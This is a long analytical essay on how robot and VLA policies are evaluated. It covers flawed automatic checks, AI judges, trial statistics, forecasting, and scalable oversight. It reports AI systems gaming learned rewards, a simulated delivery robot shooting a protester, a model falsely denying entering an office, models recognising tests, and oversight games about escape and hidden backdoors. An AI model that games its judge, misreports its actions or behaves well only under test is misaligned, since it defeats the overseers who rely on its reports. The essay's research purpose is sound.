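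Across 6,500 attempts at 65 short tasks, the built-in checks agreed with human judgement only 69% of the time. They counted some failures as successes and some successes as failures, but when Lyu and colleagues rescored four policies with a more accurate method, the success rates were much lower and the policies' ranking changed. Xiaomi's 80% success rate on single-step tasks in RoboCasa365 presumably comes from the built-in checks, so it may be too high.

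These examples are all errors about the outcome. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, studied what an outcome score leaves out even when it is correct. They took the two best systems from the 2025 BEHAVIOR contest and adjusted the contest's Q-score for safety:

sQ = average over the goals of (g × p × h)

Here g is 1 if the goal holds at the end, p is 1 if the object is upright where that matters, and h is 1 if the robot never dropped or mishandled it. In one kitchen task, the robot put three appliances in a cabinet but left the door open, for a Q-score of 3/4. It had also dropped the mixer, so its sQ was 2/4.

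Penalizing violations lowered the winner's average score only from 0.256 to 0.239 and the runner-up's from 0.192 to 0.173, across 20 tasks with ten attempts each. Yet the winner averaged 0.53 violations per attempt and the runner-up 0.59, counting only the objects the robots were supposed to handle. The penalty barely changed the scores because a dropped object often never reaches its destination, which leaves no credit to take away.

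Rasouli and colleagues report such violations in 85% of cases. Their detailed results show that the winner committed at least one violation on 17 of the 20 tasks, so the 85% refers to tasks, not attempts.

The winner also dropped or displaced other objects, such as chopping boards, on eight of the tasks. When told to cook cabbage, it achieved none of the goals and averaged 1.5 of these violations per attempt. Its Q-score was 0, the same as if it had stood still. Eight robotics experts reviewed 500 recordings of the winner and saw it put chicken on a shoe rack and a shoe in the fridge. The Q-score can't distinguish this kind of confusion from a failed grasp, which was the most common error.

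The adjusted scores still miss a lot, because they cover only objects that belong to the task. A robot that broke a vase in the hallway would lose no points. However, automatic process checks can work well when someone has named the hazard in advance. In *SafeStage*, the checks caught 99% of the violations that people marked in 240 recordings, and people agreed with 96% of the violations the checks flagged.

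### AI models as judges

In tests on physical robots, a program can't look up the position of an object such as a mug. Researchers therefore often give a vision-language model the instruction and the camera images and ask it whether the robot succeeded.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, most of them real robots. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge labels correctly, so guessing scores 50%. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. Judges did well when success depended on which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether two parts are touching, none scored above 60%. Judges tended to label unclear cases as successes, and longer reasoning didn't help. Models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than nearly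 all of the general-purpose models.

Newer models are better, though the evidence comes from a different and probably easier test. This is how often several methods agreed with people on the 65 RoboCasa365 tasks:

| Method | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- |
| Built-in check | 69% |
| Small vision-language model, given the instruction and final images | 83% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the same | 86% |
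| PROVE | 97% |
| PROVE-Lite, a faster version | 91% |

PROVE uses the same small model as the second row, so the gain comes from the procedure. A judge that has only the instruction and the final images can add requirements that the task doesn't have, such as closing a cabinet that was already open when the robot started. PROVE first lists the requirements for success, using a picture of the starting scene and an AI-generated picture of the expected result, and then checks the final images against them. Those images come from the last second of the attempt, so PROVE would still pass an attempt in which the robot dropped a mug and then set it upright.

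A judge with known error rates can still be useful. *OSCAR* (2026) checked GPT-5 against human labels on 100 recordings of real robots. It recognised 66% of the successes and 90% of the failures. If a robot's true success rate is p, this judge will on average report

0.66 × p + 0.10 × (1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.56 × p

A robot that succeeds 90% of the time gets a score of about 60%, and one that succeeds 10% of the time gets about 16%. Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true success rate, but the judge shrinks every difference between robots to 56% of its true size, so detecting a difference takes about three times as many attempts. The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same for new robots and tasks. *FailBench* gives good reason to doubt this, since its judges mostly erred in the opposite direction, by calling failures successes.

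### Robots trained to satisfy a judge

Errors matter more when the judge's scores also train the robot, because training favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that only looks right.

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes work with DeepMind in which people watched pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to the goal. A model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. But a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters couldn't judge depth from a single flat image, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue, which solved that problem.

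That example is old and used a simple simulated hand, so it is weak evidence of what current robots can do. But the same kind of failure has appeared repeatedly since, usually with an AI model in place of the human rater. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, mostly simulated, using only a model's estimate of progress as the reward. Robots reached 50% success on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on five with Gemini 3 Pro. In most of the failures, the judge estimated high progress when the robot had made little. The judges missed brief events, misread objects that were partly out of view, and gave credit for being close to the goal. With the researchers' own judge, trained partly on imperfect attempts, robots reached 50% success on 24 tasks. When that judge failed, it usually gave too little reward rather than too much. *From Demonstrations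 to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot whose predicted reward for assembling a nut kept rising although the robot never completed the task.

In those cases, anyone who checked the true success rate would have noticed the problem. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a case where this wouldn't be enough. They trained a policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from a visual judge called Robometer, then ran it on a real arm:

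| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of the drawer | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, corrected | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Each row covers 120 attempts. After training with Robometer, the robot had a higher success rate but also opened the wrong drawer almost three times as often as before, which the success rate alone did not show.

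This happens because most failed attempts hardly move anything and get low scores, while opening the wrong drawer looks like progress. In the simplest theoretical case, training multiplies the frequency of each kind of attempt by e^(score/β), where a smaller β means stronger training, and then rescales the total to 100%. Suppose that 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% do very little, with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. (The scores are invented, but the starting rates are close to those in the simulation.) With β = 0.5, successes rise to 37% and wrong drawers to 25%. Wrong drawers become more common even though successes score higher, because both replace attempts that do very little.

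Robometer's overall accuracy also hid the problem. Given one success and one failure from the starting policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues corrected the reward by rescoring each attempt on images edited to show every object not named in the instruction in its original place.

Human rewards avoid many of these errors, but someone has to label every attempt. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm to move a toy monkey onto a towel. Success rose from 5% to 75% with human rewards, to 50% with the researchers' own judge, and only to 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. With 20 attempts per result, chance could explain the gap between 75% and 50% but is very unlikely to explain the one between 75% and 10%.

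### Simulators in place of real robots

A simulator can run thousands of attempts overnight, but its results are a reliable guide to real-world performance only as far as someone has checked them against real robots. According to *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models*, scores on general suites such as LIBERO correlate only weakly with performance on real robots. SimplerEnv, a simulator built to match two real set-ups, predicted results on those set-ups well. But it doesn't support policies that use a wrist camera, and it failed to predict how recent general-purpose VLAs would perform.

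Small details of the test can also change the score. LIBERO-Plus appends extra parameters to the text of most instructions. When *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) removed them, the success rates of two versions of SmolVLA rose by up to 51.7 percentage points, while those of the other eight models changed by at most 8.2 points. Some comparisons between models reversed under different test conditions, so which policy is better may depend on the test.

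A newer approach replaces the simulator with a world model, which generates video of what would happen if the robot made a given movement. An AI judge then scores the video. The judge for *GigaWorld-1* (2026) gave the same score as people on 88% of more than 5,000 videos. However, the judge and the people scored only the generated video, so they can agree and still be wrong about the robot if, for example, the video shows a cup staying in the gripper when a real cup would slip.

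### Head-to-head comparisons

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators compare policies with each other instead of scoring them against a fixed standard. An evaluator sets up any scene and writes any instruction, then runs two policies in turn from nearly the same starting position, without being told which is which. The evaluator gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better, and explains why. In the first study, evaluators at seven universities made 612 such comparisons among seven policies, all on the same type of robot arm.

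A standard way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the strengths of the two policies. Equal policies each win half the time, and a policy that is stronger by 1 wins 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to allow for tasks of different difficulty, since two policies that both fail at an impossible task reveal nothing about which is better.

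To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 attempts in total. RoboArena's ranking matched these exhaustive results better than the ranking from a conventional evaluation, which used 44 attempts per policy on 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the exhaustive results came from the same evaluators and tasks, while the conventional evaluation used different ones. It still shows how poorly a few fixed tasks represent the variety of things people ask a robot to do.

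Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. Their preferences therefore partly reflect how the robot did the task, but they may also be rewarding it for looking competent. The ranking is only relative, so the best policy might still fail at most tasks. It's also hard to tell why a policy lost, because evaluators change the scene, the task and the wording at the same time.

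### How many attempts are enough

A few attempts reveal little about a robot's success rate, even if every attempt is judged correctly. If a robot succeeds in all ten attempts, the number used in AA-Robotics-Sim, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is at least 74%, because a robot with a 74% success rate would still succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The same reasoning applies to rare failures. If a robot fails with probability f, it completes n attempts without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/f:

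| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts needed, with no failures | Time at half an hour each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 15,000 hours |

One robot working 40 hours a week would need almost nine months to complete the 1,500 hours of testing. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5 less than four months apart, so the model might be obsolete before the test ended. Ten robots could finish in under a month, if the laboratory could afford the robots and the people to reset the scenes.

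The test is also easy to fail. One failure raises the number of attempts needed for the same conclusion from about 3,000 to about 4,700. Even a robot that fails on average only once in 10,000 attempts, ten times better than required, has about a 25% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 attempts.

These calculations assume that the judge never makes a mistake. If a robot fails once in 1,000 attempts and a person mislabels one success in 100, there will be about ten false alarms for every real failure. The GPT-5 judge from *OSCAR*, which labeled a third of successes as failures, would produce about 340 false alarms for every real failure. People would then have to review hundreds of recordings to find one failure, and they would not find it if the judge had labeled it a success.

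The same arithmetic applies even if the robot is worse than a person. A robot that loads a dish successfully one time in ten could still have a 1-in-1,000 chance of putting something flammable on a hot burner, and ruling that out takes the same 3,000 attempts. Weak robots are also hard to compare with one another. If one robot succeeds 10% of the time and another 20%, the worse one will do at least as well in about a quarter of tests with 20 attempts each. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 200 attempts per robot.

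Researchers rarely run that many trials. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* found that only 17% of papers report confidence intervals or similar estimates of uncertainty. In *VLA-REPLICA*, three rounds of the same tests on a real arm gave success rates of 26%, 28% and 34%. When Rasouli and colleagues reran the BEHAVIOR winner's published model, its scores on three of the 50 tasks differed from the official ones by more than 27 points. They suspect that small random changes in how the simulator draws the scene caused the differences. Each task gets ten attempts, and many of these end in complete success or complete failure, so a few gaps of that size are to be expected.

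## Predicting when robots become hard to evaluate

A system is hard to evaluate when the available evaluators can't reliably tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable with the resources they have. For example, a laboratory that can't run 3,000 attempts can't show that its robot fails less than once in 1,000, even if it's easy to tell whether each attempt worked. Systems can become hard to evaluate for at least four reasons, which are unlikely to arise at the same time.

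### Four thresholds

Beyond the outcome threshold, people can't tell whether the finished work is good. Today's benchmarks are far below that threshold. Artificial Analysis counts its coffee task as a success if at least 150 millilitres of water go through the dripper and the robot spills no more than 5%. Its plant-watering task requires at least 60 millilitres in every pot. Anyone could check these results with a measuring jug. Some results are harder to inspect afterwards, such as a wire connection behind a plastered wall, or chicken that sat in a warm kitchen overnight before the robot put it in the fridge.

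A robot can also complete its task in a terrible way, which a test of the outcome alone can miss. In Kezin, hronir and Chua's *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (2026), GPT-5.6 controlled a simulated delivery robot. In 21 of 30 runs, it shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance, then carried on with the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. A test that checked only whether the package arrived could pass GPT-5.6, but anyone watching would notice the shooting, even without expertise.

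Beyond the plan threshold, people can't predict a plan's results by reading it. SayCan's four-line plans were easy to read, but a coding agent's program may not be. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) points out that people would struggle to evaluate an entire code base written by a language model, because it could contain many subtle bugs. VLAs like π0 were past this threshold from the start, since people can't interpret a chunk of 50 future joint commands. π0 is far less capable than the coding agents, so robots don't cross this threshold in order of ability.

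The trial threshold depends on how much testing a budget can cover. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes RoboColosseum, a project with the AI company Hugging Face that plans to offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 physical robots. At half an hour per attempt, including the time to reset the scene, that is 20,000 attempts. If a single policy used them all without failing, the results would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 6,700. If twenty policies shared the attempts equally and none failed, the results would only rule out a rate above about 1 in 333 for each policy.

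Comparing robots takes more attempts as they improve. Showing that one robot fails half as often as another takes about 55 attempts per robot if the failure rates are 50% and 25%, but about 2,300 if they are 2% and 1%. Paxton (2026) quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna, who told a workshop that "evaluation is the bottleneck" because a good signal takes so long to get once models do fairly well.

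Beyond the transfer threshold, a robot's behaviour in tests no longer predicts its behaviour in use. For some VLAs, moving a camera is enough to cause this problem. The problem is worse if the system can recognise a test.

### When demands outgrow the evaluator

Leike drew the general problem as a graph with two lines. As AI progresses, the difficulty of the tasks it can do rises, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate doesn't. He expected training on human ratings to start failing roughly where the lines cross.

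His picture needs two changes to work for robots. Evaluators can improve, for example by getting better tools. And the relevant difficulty is how hard the work is to judge, which can be very different from how hard it is to do. Let D be the difficulty of judging the work that people give to robots, and E the greatest difficulty that evaluators can handle with acceptable error and cost. If both rise steadily, then after t years

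D = D₀ + r × t and E = E₀ + s × t

and the lines cross when

t = (E₀ − D₀) / (r − s)

If s is at least as large as r, they never cross. Suppose that evaluators start 10 units ahead and that the demands rise by 5 units a year (the numbers are invented):

| Evaluators' improvement per year | Time until the lines cross |
| --- | --- |
| 0 units | 2 years |
| 3 units | 5 years |
| 4 units | 10 years |
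| 5 units or more | never |

The robots improve at the same rate in every row. A forecaster who knew that rate exactly, but not whether evaluators improve by 3 or 4 units a year, could not tell whether the crossing was five or ten years away.

A capability curve isn't enough to estimate even r. When a robot gets better at putting dishes in a rack, judging the result is as easy as before. The demands on evaluators rise when people respond to the improvement by giving the robot longer, more dangerous or unsupervised jobs. Each threshold also has its own D and E, so there are four dates to predict.

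The trial threshold can be measured in attempts. Ruling out a failure rate of f takes about 3/f attempts without a failure, so evaluators cross the threshold when they can't run that many. The number required depends on the tolerable failure rate, not on the robot's ability. The tolerable rate is lower for carrying hot soup near a toddler than for sorting socks.

### How well people have forecast robots

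Forecasts of robot progress have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of predictions about general-purpose and household robots. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 a South Korean minister predicted that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

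Some recent forecasts about specific tasks have instead been too cautious. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, including buttoning a dress shirt and opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years. Scientific American reported that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Both kinds of error can occur because unlocking a door on video is much easier than putting a robot in every home.

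Trends might do better than expert guesses, but robotics has few long records to extrapolate from. It Can Think!'s *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that the field has many benchmarks but few leaderboards that anyone keeps up to date. One of the few is the Robot Intelligence Index from the company Playground, which rates policies on a scale like the one for chess players. If one policy has a higher rating than another, its odds of outscoring the other on the same benchmark are

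odds = 10^(difference in rating / 400)

In November 2026, π0 was rated about 1250 and GPT-6.2 Astra 2051. The difference of about 800 points gives Astra odds of roughly 100 to 1 of beating π0.

Playground measures progress by the leading policy's odds of beating π0. These odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

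These figures can be used to test trend forecasting. The leader's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026. At that pace, they would have risen by about a quarter over the next three months, but they rose more than ninefold. A trend forecast would have missed by even more on precision tasks. It would have predicted no gain, because there had been no measurable progress for a year, but the leader's odds then rose 21-fold in three months.

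The new trend may be no more reliable than the old one. From September until well into November, the leader's odds stayed near 20 to 1. Then, within eight days, Claude Fable 5.2 raised them to 50 to 1 and GPT-6.2 Astra to 104 to 1. A curve through these points doubles every five weeks, but depends mostly on those two releases.

Coding ability didn't give much warning either. Across 21 language models, those with better coding scores usually have better robot ratings (rank correlation 0.81). Yet GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than the earlier models' coding scores would predict, which makes its odds nine times as good as predicted. Playground suspects that the leading developers have begun to fine-tune their models for robots, but its public results can't confirm this. If they have, the jump might be a one-time gain from starting to fine-tune or the first of a long series of gains,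 and the ratings alone can't show which.

### Odds of winning and odds of finishing

The index measures performance relative to π0, which is a weak opponent. On NVIDIA's leaderboard for the RoboLab benchmark, π0 succeeds in 6.4%, 1.9% and 0.5% of trials in three sets of results. If π0 had a 0.5% success rate and a rival had a 5% success rate, with 220 attempts each, the rival would outscore π0 more than 99% of the time despite failing in 95% of its trials.

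Playground therefore gives separate projections for finishing tasks. They apply to the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark on real robots, one year from November 2026:

| | Now | In a year, at the two-year pace | In a year, at the pace since September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardest tasks fully finished | 1 in 10 | about a quarter | about 9 in 10 |
| Time per finished task | 30 minutes | about 12 minutes | about 3 minutes |
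| Model cost per finished task | $115 | about $46 | about $12 |

The time and cost include failed attempts. They fall only because the robot fails less often, since each attempt takes about three minutes and costs around $12 in every column.

Playground's projections of 90% at the faster pace and 25% at the slower one are lower than they would be if the odds of finishing a task grew as fast as the index. Doubling every five weeks for a year multiplies the odds by about 1,350, which would take a robot from finishing one task in ten to finishing more than 99%. The slower pace would take it to 37%. The lower projections imply that Playground expects the odds of finishing to grow more slowly than the odds of outscoring π0.

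The fast projection extends three months of data to a full year, and the slow one assumes that little has changed since September. The gap between them is the best indication of how uncertain the forecast is. Playground also has a commercial interest, since it offers to evaluate developers' models and benefits if they believe that the rankings matter and change quickly. That doesn't make its ratings wrong, and it also publishes less exciting results, such as the $115 cost and the finding that dedicated robot models are still on the slower trend.

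Neither projection gives a date for any of the four thresholds. A robot that finished nine tasks in ten would be easy to judge on each attempt, because someone could watch for three minutes and check the result. But its failures would be rarer, so studying them would take more trials, and its owner would have less reason to keep watching.

### Judges weaker than the system they judge

Scalable oversight is the study of how to judge work that people can't judge well unaided, often with help from AI. Nearly all the evidence comes from text and code. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did much better than both the model alone and their own earlier attempts without it.

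A related line of research trains strong models on weak supervision. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it, the question is whether a strong model can surpass a weaker one when it learns from the weaker model's labels. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a training method that let the student trust its own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

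(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, a student trained on the teacher's answers scores 80%, and the same student trained on correct answers scores 90%, then the teacher's answers were enough to recover two-thirds of the gap. The models Burns and colleagues tested are now several generations old. Their method also improves the model that does the task, rather than the evaluator's ability to judge it. They needed the correct answers to find out that the student had surpassed its teacher, and an evaluator past the outcome threshold doesn't have those answers.

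Other researchers let strong models help a weak judge directly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares a judge's accuracy when it answers alone with its accuracy when it reads a debate between two stronger models or takes advice from one. Studies of this kind have found that a stronger model can improve the judge's accuracy. But the theory of debate guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters have finished training on the judge's verdicts, and the researchers didn't train the debaters in this experiment.

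In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent who tries to get past it, and measured what happens as the gap in ability between them grows. They rated models separately in each role, using the same formula as Playground. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until general ability reaches some minimum, then rises linearly with it, then levels off when there is nothing left to learn. A large gain in general ability may therefore bring little or no gain in oversight skill.

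| Game | What the guard does | Success against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | picks the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | finds the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spots a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stops an AI escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate's rate is less impressive than it looks, because choosing between two sides at random is also right half the time. The low rate for code probably depends on extending the fitted lines beyond the tested models, since the strongest opponents beat even the weakest guards only slightly more than half the time. Stronger models were more likely to produce a flawed program that still ran correctly on the ordinary tests, but they didn't hide the flaws any better.

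For robots, the differences between games matter more than the exact rates. In Debate, better models made better judges, but the debaters' rating stayed about the same. In the code game, attackers gained more from general ability than guards did. In the crossing model, s was larger than r for one task and smaller for the other, even though the same models played both.

Engels and colleagues also studied oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, as they do for a robot's steps. Adding stages helps only where the task already favours the guard. If the total gap is 400 points, general ability translates fully into skill on both sides, and neither side has an advantage in the game, one stage succeeds 9% of the time and two stages of 200 points both succeed 6% of the time. If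 the game instead gives guards a head start of 400 points, the figures are 50% for one stage and 58% for two.

Physical tasks are easier to evaluate when their results are visible. Leike says that chess is easy to evaluate because you can just look at who won, and checking whether a dish is in a rack is similarly easy. He argues more generally that judging a task is easier than doing it. For example, someone who couldn't program a robot to fold a shirt can still see whether the shirt is folded.

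Most robots also aren't trying to fool anyone, unlike the opponents in these games, so a clumsy grasp is easy to see. Failures become harder to see if developers train robots on a judge's scores, because training then rewards behaviour that the judge mistakenly scores highly, as with the simulated hand that only appeared to be grasping an object.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) is about AI research, but its distinctions are useful for robots too. It calls a task fuzzy if there are no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Whether a kitchen is tidy is easy to judge, but whether a robot is safe to leave alone with a child is closer to the hard kind, because the answer rests on many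 separate tests that may all miss the same problems.

They also argue that most fields correct their mistakes by trying again, provided that the mistakes are noticeable and don't do too much harm. This works for robots that break plates, but if a robot could seriously injure someone, people need to judge it reliably before they see it make that mistake.

A newer approach limits a system while it works. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods for making agents cautious with conformal methods, which use errors on past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. This is attractive for robots because they could stop and ask when an action crosses the threshold. But such guarantees usually assume that new cases resemble past ones, and VLAs often fail on cases that don't.

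### When a passed test is weak evidence

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky wishes that AI safety research were like car safety research. With cars, a test crash gives a pretty good idea of what would happen in a real one, most faults show up when the stakes are low, and the worst case is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. He gives four reasons why AI may not stay like that.

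A system might only appear to behave well, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong appeared to be clean while his rivals failed drug tests. It might behave well only while people have power over it, as King Lear's daughters did until he gave up his kingdom. Today's systems might also be too limited to show the behaviour that worries researchers, and Karnofsky compares studying them to studying human medicine only in mice. Nobody has experience with systems far more capable than people.

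Most current robots are still more like the car. A robot that can't pick up a plate in a test won't pick one up at home either, and it has no opportunity to seize power. In Karnofsky's other example, Volkswagen programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and the engines emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. He guesses that regulators caught this through road tests and by examining the software. Both methods would work for many household robots, but large neural networks are harder to examine, and nobody should give a robot a real chance to hurt someone just to see what it does.

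Monitoring a robot in normal use can catch some of what tests miss, but this may be getting harder too. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common safeguard in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning, so that the monitored agent can be stopped before it causes harm. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected in May.

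A language model might also recognise a test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that reveals a test to the model taking it by naming a file "scheming_test.py". A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but its good behaviour is weaker evidence if it would have a reason to behave well just for the test. This concern applies to robots controlled by language models, and hardly at all to a VLA that copies demonstrations. A general-purpose model can probably recognise a simulated kitchen easily. A real kitchen is less obviously a test, which is another reason to run physical trials.

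Tests can mislead even when the model doesn't know it's being tested. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five Claude models through six everyday situations, first as text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so these rates aren't typical. The results still show that a text test can't replace a robot test, and that a robot's own report is poor evidence of what it did.

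In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which means inspecting the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which means studying the system that produced it, including how it was trained and how it behaves elsewhere. He hopes to use an AI's behaviour on tasks with easily judged outputs to predict its behaviour on tasks where the outputs are hard to judge. He thinks observing behaviour can be extremely powerful for this, as long as the AI isn't deliberately misleading its observers.

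Process-focused evaluation of a robot would mean watching how it tightens bolts that people can test, then trusting it with bolts they can't reach. This is reasonable, but success on one kind of task has been a poor predictor of how much performance drops on another. Evaluators need better evidence about what carries over between tasks before this method can replace inspecting the bolts.

### Whether evaluators will keep up

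One view is that unreliable movement will keep robots easy to judge for years. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* reported in August 2026 that robots still struggled with simple tasks like untangling cables and chopping vegetables. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also found that robots struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving cars as a notable exception. The dishes and laundry tasks in AA-Robotics-Sim also fit this view. While robots fail this often, people will watch them, limit them to tasks where mistakes do little harm, and see most of the failures.

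This argument is good for the outcome threshold but weak for the others. Haiku 5.5 didn't need much dexterity to be dangerous with a knife. Average clumsiness also hides the tasks that a robot already does every time, which are the ones people will stop watching. People are bad at guessing which tasks those will be. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) discusses the old observation that many things that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse, so someone who has seen a robot fail to load a dishwasher has learned very little about whether it can wire a plug.

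Another view is that progress can be too abrupt to predict from trends. Anthropic's robot-dog experiments are the best example. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks by itself and got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7, also without human help, was about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team at every task the people had completed. They add that language models are still far from solving robotics.

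Part of this abruptness comes from measuring whole tasks. Because failures compound, a small gain per step can more than double a robot's success on a 20-step task. An early obstacle, such as a connection problem, can also prevent a test from measuring any of the abilities needed later in the task. Better measurements would make such jumps less surprising, but they wouldn't have predicted the eight days in November when new models arrived with much better ratings than expected from their coding scores.

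But a robot can suddenly become more capable without becoming harder to oversee. The robot dog became much faster, and anyone could still see whether it had done its task. Abrupt progress is most worrying where evaluators need a long time to prepare, because they may get three months' notice for work that takes a year, such as arranging thousands of physical trials or agreeing on safety rules for homes.

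The more hopeful view is that AI assistance will let evaluators keep up with robots. AI already helps on a small scale. PRM-as-a-Judge, a leaderboard from March 2026, uses an AI model to score progress in public videos of real robot trials, and PROVE's procedure agreed with people far more often than a simulator's built-in check did. An assistant only has to point out when the robot dropped a cup, and a person can then watch five seconds of video instead of an hour.

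It is hard to know what an AI assistant has missed. Leike calls it a core open problem to know when to trust an assistant on work that you can't check directly, and Carlsmith doubts that AI help would let average online workers evaluate new research in string theory. Bowkis and colleagues add that models with the same training may make the same mistakes. If one version of a model steers the robot and another judges the video, both might mistake a glass door for an open doorway. Assistance seems likely to help evaluators keep up with long recordings of ordinary tasks, but there is much less evidence that it helps them find faults that no camera shows.

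### Measurements that would give early warning

None of these disagreements can be settled with capability scores, because they are about the evaluators. Each threshold suggests something to measure:

| Threshold | Measurement | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Share of known flaws that evaluators miss | More misses as tasks get longer or harder to see |
| Plan | People's predictions of what a plan will do, compared with what happens | Reading the plan stops improving the predictions |
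| Trial | Number of affordable attempts, compared with 3/f | Too few attempts for the jobs people want to assign |
| Transfer | Failure rates in tests and in unannounced checks during normal use | A gap that widens with newer models |

Leike proposed a good method for the first of these. Researchers take a real piece of work, make a second version with a deliberate flaw, and show each evaluator only one of the two. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they know the right answer even if the work is otherwise too hard to judge. Giving half of the evaluators an AI assistant shows how much it helps. OpenAI tried this with summaries of text, and people found more of the flaws when they had critiques written by a model.

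Researchers could record a robot assembling a shelf, then record the same job with one screw left loose. Suppose that evaluators miss 4% of such flaws in one-minute recordings, 8% in five-minute ones and 20% in twenty-minute ones, and that people will tolerate a 10% miss rate. The evaluators' limit is then a little over six minutes. If robots' jobs now average three minutes and double in length every year, the average job will reach that limit in about a year. (These numbers are also invented.) About 140 planted flaws at each length would be enough to measure a 10% miss rate to within five percentage points.

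This lets people estimate the crossing model, with both lines measured in minutes. Repeating the test every few months would show whether better tools are moving the evaluators' limit and how quickly. Besides clip length, researchers could vary how much of the scene the camera can see or how long a fault takes to show. Annotators of AI-generated robot videos agreed less about failures in long clips than in short ones, which hints at the expected pattern.

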